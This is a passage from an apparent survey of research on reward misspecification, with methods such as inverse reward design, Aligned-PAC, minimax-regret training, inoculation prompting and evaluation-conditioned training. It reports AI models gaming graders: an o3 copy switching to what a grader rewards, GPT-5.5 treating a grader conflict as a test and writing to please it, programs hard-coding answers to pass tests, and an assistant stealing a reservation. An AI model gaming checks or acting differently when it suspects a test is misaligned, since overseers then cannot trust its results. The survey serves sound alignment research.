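| New documents describe a grader that rewards something else, which the user does not want | switches to what the grader rewards | keeps the old exploit | does what the user wants |
| The user makes clear that a familiar exploit is unwanted, but it still scores | exploits | exploits | solves the task |
| An unfamiliar kind of task has an obvious scoring flaw, and the user wants an honest solution | exploits | solves the task | solves the task |

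The late copy of o3 behaved as the first column predicts in the situation with new documents, and Marks's model comes close to doing so with unfamiliar flaws. But the o3 copy never received safety training, and Marks's model was built to please reward models, so their combined results don't establish which of the three a released model acts on. A released model might also act on different ones in different settings.

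A model that recognises the experiment could also hide a goal of scoring well. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. A model with that goal would have a reason to do the same on a test of alignment. Partly for this reason, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

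## What extra information separates the target from the proxy

If a wrong program passes a set of tests, more training on the same tests will not reveal the mistake. Researchers have looked for the missing information in the designer's reasons for choosing the proxy, additional requirements, cases where the proxy and the target disagree, and descriptions of the proxy's flaws.

### The proxy as evidence

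A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind, and the function may make no sense outside them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. Their robot works out which true rewards would have led her to choose this proxy for the situations she was considering. They assume that

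P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward that the proxy earns in training)

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing reward functions. This is like the formula for a noisy judge, except that she is choosing between reward functions instead of pieces of behaviour.

Suppose a robot has to cross a map to reach a destination. Its designer either does not mind if it crosses lava or minds enough to take off 3 points, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. The designer can write a proxy that penalises lava or one that ignores it, and she writes the one that ignores it.

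If the training map has no lava, both proxies send the robot along the same route and earn the same true reward. She was equally likely to write either one, whatever she thinks of lava, so the robot learns nothing from her choice and the probabilities stay at 50 per cent each.

Now suppose the direct route on the training map crosses lava. That route is worth 5 points if the designer does not mind lava and 2 if she does, while a detour is worth 4 either way. With β = 1, a designer who does not mind lava writes the proxy that ignores lava with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴), or 73 per cent. A designer who does mind writes that proxy with probability e²/(e² + e⁴), or 12 per cent. Given that proxy, the robot should be 86 per cent confident that she does not mind lava, since 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86.

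The same reasoning applies to tests. Suppose a developer rewards programs for passing tests, but has tried this reward only on tasks where every passing program was correct. The choice of reward is then no evidence that the developer wants incorrect programs that pass. A learner that reasons this way discovers where the reward is uninformative, but not what the developer wants.

The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose it meets the map with lava only after training, and assigns a 20 per cent probability that the designer minds lava. The direct route then averages 4.4 points and the detour 4, so a robot that maximises the average walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot consider a sample of plausible rewards and choose the route with the highest worst-case score. That favours the detour, which scores at least 4 points, while the direct route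 could score only 2.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on maps of dirt and grass, then added lava to 5 per cent of the squares. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. The method also helped when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot could not tell which one the designer would trust, and it went to a target that both recognised.

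In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square as 50 numbers. The method worked nearly as well when the proxy depended directly on those numbers. All the robots did much worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

No human designers took part in these experiments, and the formula assumes a simple kind of human error that doesn't cover a designer who always forgets the same kind of hazard, even when it is in front of her. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the robot has to know: the proxy, the alternatives the designer could have chosen, and how an agent would behave under each. The robot also needs a prior over true rewards, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method will do badly if that prior includes nothing close to the true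 reward. The caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things too, such as an unexpected pot of gold.

Additional proxies provide more evidence about the target. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and the robot treats them all as observations of one true reward. Each function then only has to work in its own environment, so the designer doesn't have to find one that works in all of them.

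### Many partial requirements

Multiple proxies can also be used to test whether a learner has gone beyond the ones it trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a framework for this called *Aligned-PAC*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes guarantees, like Angluin and Laird's for flipped labels, that a learner will have a low error rate with high probability. Those guarantees cover new examples of a task, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want guarantees that cover new requirements.

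In this framework, a proxy is a requirement with three parts: a loss that measures failure, a distribution of cases to measure it on, and a threshold for acceptable loss. For the task of listing shared elements, a proxy could require the output to be in order (loss) on lists containing numbers above eight (distribution) at least 99 per cent of the time (threshold). ChatGPT's program might fail that requirement and satisfy many others.

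The thresholds stop a learner from offsetting failure on one requirement with success on another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a car that learns to imitate human drivers. A model can improve its average score by predicting more precisely where people drive on wide, empty roads, even while it gets worse at rare hazards. If handling hazards is a separate requirement, better imitation on empty roads stops counting once it is good enough, and it cannot make up for a collision.

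The developer draws some requirements from the family for training and later draws new ones for validation. For each requirement, the violation is the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not. The *misalignment gap* is the average squared violation across the family minus the same average across the training requirements. A small gap implies small violations across the family only if the violations in training were also small.

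To estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw N fresh requirements and test k examples of each, where

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this gives 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. The developer also has to measure violations on the training requirements with the same number of new examples, so the total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

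An error of 0.1 allows violations well above 0.1, because the violations are squared. With losses between 0 and 1, a model that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would have an average squared violation of 0.09. Reducing the error to 0.01 with this method would take about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a more efficient method, for which the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and prove that no method can in general improve on this by more than a constant factor.

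Checking that serious violations are rare takes far fewer examples. Suppose a developer tests 60 fresh requirements with 35 examples each, 2,100 in all, and accepts the model only if it passes every one. A model whose true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than a tenth of requirements has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. However, a good model can fail by bad luck, especially if its true loss is close to some of the thresholds.

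These guarantees assume that the developer stops changing the model before validation. A developer who keeps retraining until the model passes is using the validation requirements for training, and needs new requirements for the next test.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose *proxy-boosting*, a way to train on many requirements. It trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models satisfied least well, and then picks one of the models at random for each use. The average loss satisfies every training requirement, assuming that some single model satisfies nearly all requirements with room to spare and that training always comes close to the best result for any weighting. The number of models can be very large. With 100 requirements and a guaranteed weighted margin of 0.1 in each round, the guarantee requires about 24,000 models, although fewer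 might be enough in practice.

How many training requirements a learner needs before it satisfies unseen ones is an open question. The validation results don't answer it because they only measure a finished model. All the guarantees also cover only requirements that the family represents. If nobody thought to include lists with large numbers, a model can pass every validation test and still write ChatGPT's sorting program. Drawing thousands of near-duplicates of one requirement would not help. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements, but note that it might have the same blind spots as the learner.

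### Finding cases where the rules disagree

Ordinary training may never correct a proxy goal that fails only in rare cases, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues use *minimax-regret* training to find those cases. An adversary chooses the situations where the agent has the highest *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. A mouse that goes to the corner can lose the whole score when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary chooses those layouts until the mouse learns to look for cheese.

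Using regret instead of a low score matters because some layouts may be impossible. An adversary that looked for low scores could keep choosing mazes where no mouse can reach the cheese. No mouse could do better in those mazes, so their regret is zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible result on this measure is also within ε of the best average score for any mixture of the available layouts. A policy that pursues the proxy goal therefore can't do well on this measure just because the cases where the proxy fails are rare. The theorem assumes an ideal adversary, but with a weaker one, the bound loosens only in proportion to the adversary's shortfall. In their experiments with simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents that pursued the proxy.

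Training must be able to reach the layouts that expose the proxy goal, and the reward in those layouts must be correct. The developer does not need to know what the proxy goal is or which layouts expose it. CoinRun meets the second condition because its reward was always for the coin. A weak set of tests does not, because ChatGPT's sorting program earns full marks and so has no regret under that reward.

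Another approach finds several rules that fit the labels and looks for cases that separate them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand, which could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. The method trains one network with two or more outputs, each of which must fit the labels. It also gives the network unlabelled pictures from the setting where it will be used, and penalises outputs whose answers on those pictures predict each other. One output may then follow the animal and another the background.

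Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because an output that always gave the opposite answer on the new pictures would disagree every time while using the same feature. By contrast, if cows and camels each appear equally often on grass and sand, an animal classifier and a background classifier agree half the time, and knowing one answer does not help predict the other.

The developer then asks for correct labels on the pictures where the outputs differ most, and keeps the output that gets the most right. One labeled picture of a cow in the desert can be enough to choose between them. When the unintended feature matched the label perfectly in training, Lee and colleagues did better with 4 such labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

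The few labels choose between the rules the network has found, and the target may not be among them. In the eight-case example, one such label would still leave eight possible rules. Both outputs might also follow unintended features. The unlabelled pictures have to include some on which the rules differ, because a collection with no cows on sand would give the outputs no pictures on which to differ.

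The person who supplies the labels matters too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that an agent that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels may learn to predict the engineer's verdicts, like the reporter in the vault example. Asking the same engineer about code with faults too subtle for them to notice would favour predicting their verdicts, so the query has to go to someone with better information.

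### Asking for the flaw during training

A developer who knows what is wrong with the training data but cannot fix it can use *inoculation prompting*. This method adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-2-7B, on Python exercise solutions that passed a visible test by returning a fixed answer. Models whose training prompts asked for code that would work only on the provided test later wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks than models trained on the same solutions without the instruction.

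With two of the four instructions Wichers and colleagues tried, the model performed better than it had before this training, although every solution it trained on was a hack. They think it learned to follow instructions and write valid Python from those solutions. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so the benefit did not come just from changing the prompt between training and use.

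The same technique worked on other kinds of flaw. In one dataset, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings. An instruction to rate such reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy that a model lost by learning this pattern. A specific instruction worked better than a vague one, and an instruction that named the wrong feature did much worse. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, permission to cheat had a similar effect, but it reduced other misbehaviour and not the cheating.

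Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain the effect as *explaining away*. When training maximises a reward r with a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where x is the prompt, y the response and β the strength of the penalty. If the reward depends on several independent concepts, such as correctness and a cheerful tone, the exponential splits into one factor for each. An instruction that already makes cheerful answers likely takes over the work of that factor, so training has no need to make the model more cheerful in general.

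A simplified example shows why the strength of the instruction should matter. Suppose a model hacks 10 per cent of the time on ordinary prompts, and 90 per cent of the training solutions are hacks. Training adjusts the model until it hacks 90 per cent of the time on the training prompts. Suppose also that any change in the odds of hacking on those prompts applies equally to ordinary prompts.

| Hacking on the training prompts before training | Change in odds during training | Hacking on ordinary prompts afterwards |
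|---|---|---|
| 10% (no instruction) | 81 times higher | 90% |
| 50% (weak instruction) | 9 times higher | 50% |
| 90% (strong instruction) | none | 10% |

Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other comparisons. But their instructions also worked as inoculations for the Qwen model, even though none of them made it hack before training. The model may have learned to follow the instruction during training, after which the instruction could explain the hacks.

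The method is also sensitive to wording. In an experiment on agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. The explaining-away account gives no obvious reason for such a large difference.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that a developer can also remove a concept's influence by subtracting a score for it from the reward, deleting the data that teach it, or steering the model's hidden states towards the concept during training. They tested these methods by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5 per cent of a model's training data. Each method reduced the traits, though deleting individual pieces of text was less reliable for traits that were spread across a whole response. They also compare the preferred and rejected responses in a dataset to list concepts that a model might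 learn from it. The list can reveal a flaw nobody had noticed, but a person still has to decide which concepts are unwanted.

An inoculation can become less effective if ordinary prompts resemble the instruction. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this with an invented word that no ordinary prompt would contain. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a special context marked by that word. They then fine-tuned it on harmful financial, medical and sports advice with the word in the prompt, and tested it without the word.

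The model gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model without the special documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. The model still picked up harmless features of the data, such as answering in German. Using the same prompts without the documents did not help, so the model must have learned what the word meant.

However, ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further, reduced broader misbehaviour about as much, and preserved more of the harmless features. The results did not carry over reliably to models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the training context brought some of the bad behaviour back even without the special word.

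### Describing the reward and the evaluator

Inoculation requires someone to know the flaw. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) try to infer the flaw from training. They train a model on the flawed reward and save samples of its outputs and scores during training. Another language model reads samples with widely varying scores and writes eight guesses at what the reward favours. The researchers test each guess by putting it in an untrained model's prompt, and keep the guess that raises that model's reward most.

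In one task, the prompt asked for a response within a word limit, but the reward went to responses that exceeded it, and the procedure described this rule correctly. In another, it identified that the reward favoured answers by Google's Gemini regardless of their quality.

Yan and Hewitt then train a new model from the start, with the description in half of the prompts. They want the model's written reasoning to reveal what it is doing, so that a second model can monitor it. The share of hacks that the monitor caught rose from 18 to 85 per cent, but the average hacking rate across three tasks and three models fell only from 87 to 79 per cent.

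This is less surprising because the two methods use their instructions differently. In inoculation prompting, the prompt describes the flaw when the model is trained on a response, so the prompt can account for the response. Yan and Hewitt include the description when the model writes the response but remove it when the model is trained on that response. The model therefore learns to state and pursue the flawed reward without being told to. Their method gives developers information about the proxy that they could use to correct the reward or write an inoculation prompt.

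In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell the model how good each piece of feedback is. They attach a description of the evaluator to every training example, then describe a better evaluator when the model is in use. They hope the model will learn how its answers should depend on the evaluator and extend that pattern to the better one, which did not appear in training.

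In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each article labelled by viewpoint. They then asked for answers under the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. A language model judged how evenly each model treated pairs of requests from opposite sides.

| Model | Even-handed |
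|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Not fine-tuned | 82.0% |

The shuffled labels made no difference, so the improvement depended on what the labels meant. But the correct labels recovered less than half of the even-handedness that the biased training had removed. A developer who cared only about this measure would have done better to skip the fine-tuning. However, the original model refused 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for the fine-tuned model. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores.

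In the second experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The label was a number, s, for how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and it ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and wrongly accepting it earned s points. At the end, Harris and colleagues set the label to zero, meaning the evaluator could not be swayed.

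Across nine runs, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 per cent without labels. In six runs it learned to use the label, but in the other three it did not and kept agreeing with the user. The task was also easier than training only on bad feedback would have been, because under the stricter labels (s below 1) the reward already favoured the target, the honest answer.

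For a harder target, the method depends on what the model takes "a better evaluator" to mean. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a reporter, the human simulator, that predicts what a person would believe. Evaluation-conditioned training in effect trains the model to simulate an ideal person. If the model's concept of an unbiased evaluator is someone most people would call unbiased, the label selects another proxy.

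### What each method must already know

| Method | What someone has to supply | What happens if it is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | the training setting, the alternative proxies and a prior that includes the true reward | the robot trusts the proxy in the wrong places |
| Aligned-PAC validation | a family of measurable requirements that represents the target | the model can fail in ways no requirement covers |
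| Minimax-regret training | correct rewards wherever the proxy and the target differ | the adversary sees no regret in exploiting the error |
| Several hypotheses and a query | unlabelled cases that separate the rules, and correct labels for a few | the labels select an unintended rule |
| Inoculation prompting | a description of the flaw | the model learns the flaw as ordinary behaviour |
| Reward descriptions | samples with varied rewards, and someone who can recognise the flaw | the model goes on pursuing the proxy |
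| Evaluation-conditioned training | accurate descriptions of the evaluators, and a model that knows what a better one would want | the model follows its own idea of a good evaluator |

Describing a flaw can be much easier than defining the target. A developer can ask for code that works only on the visible tests without being able to say what correct code is in every case. But inoculation only stops the model from learning the flaw. What the model does instead depends on what it already knew and what else it learns from the data, so the method is better suited to a model that already has the target concept than to one that lacks it.

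Labels and rewards for distinguishing cases carry information about the target itself, so they are more useful to a learner that does not yet have the concept. They are also the hardest to obtain when the judge has limited information. The user in Dragan's restaurant example cannot label the stolen reservation correctly, but someone who reads the booking system's log could, and could also write a requirement that the assistant leave other people's reservations alone. Until someone does either, the assistant can learn only from the user's thumbs up.
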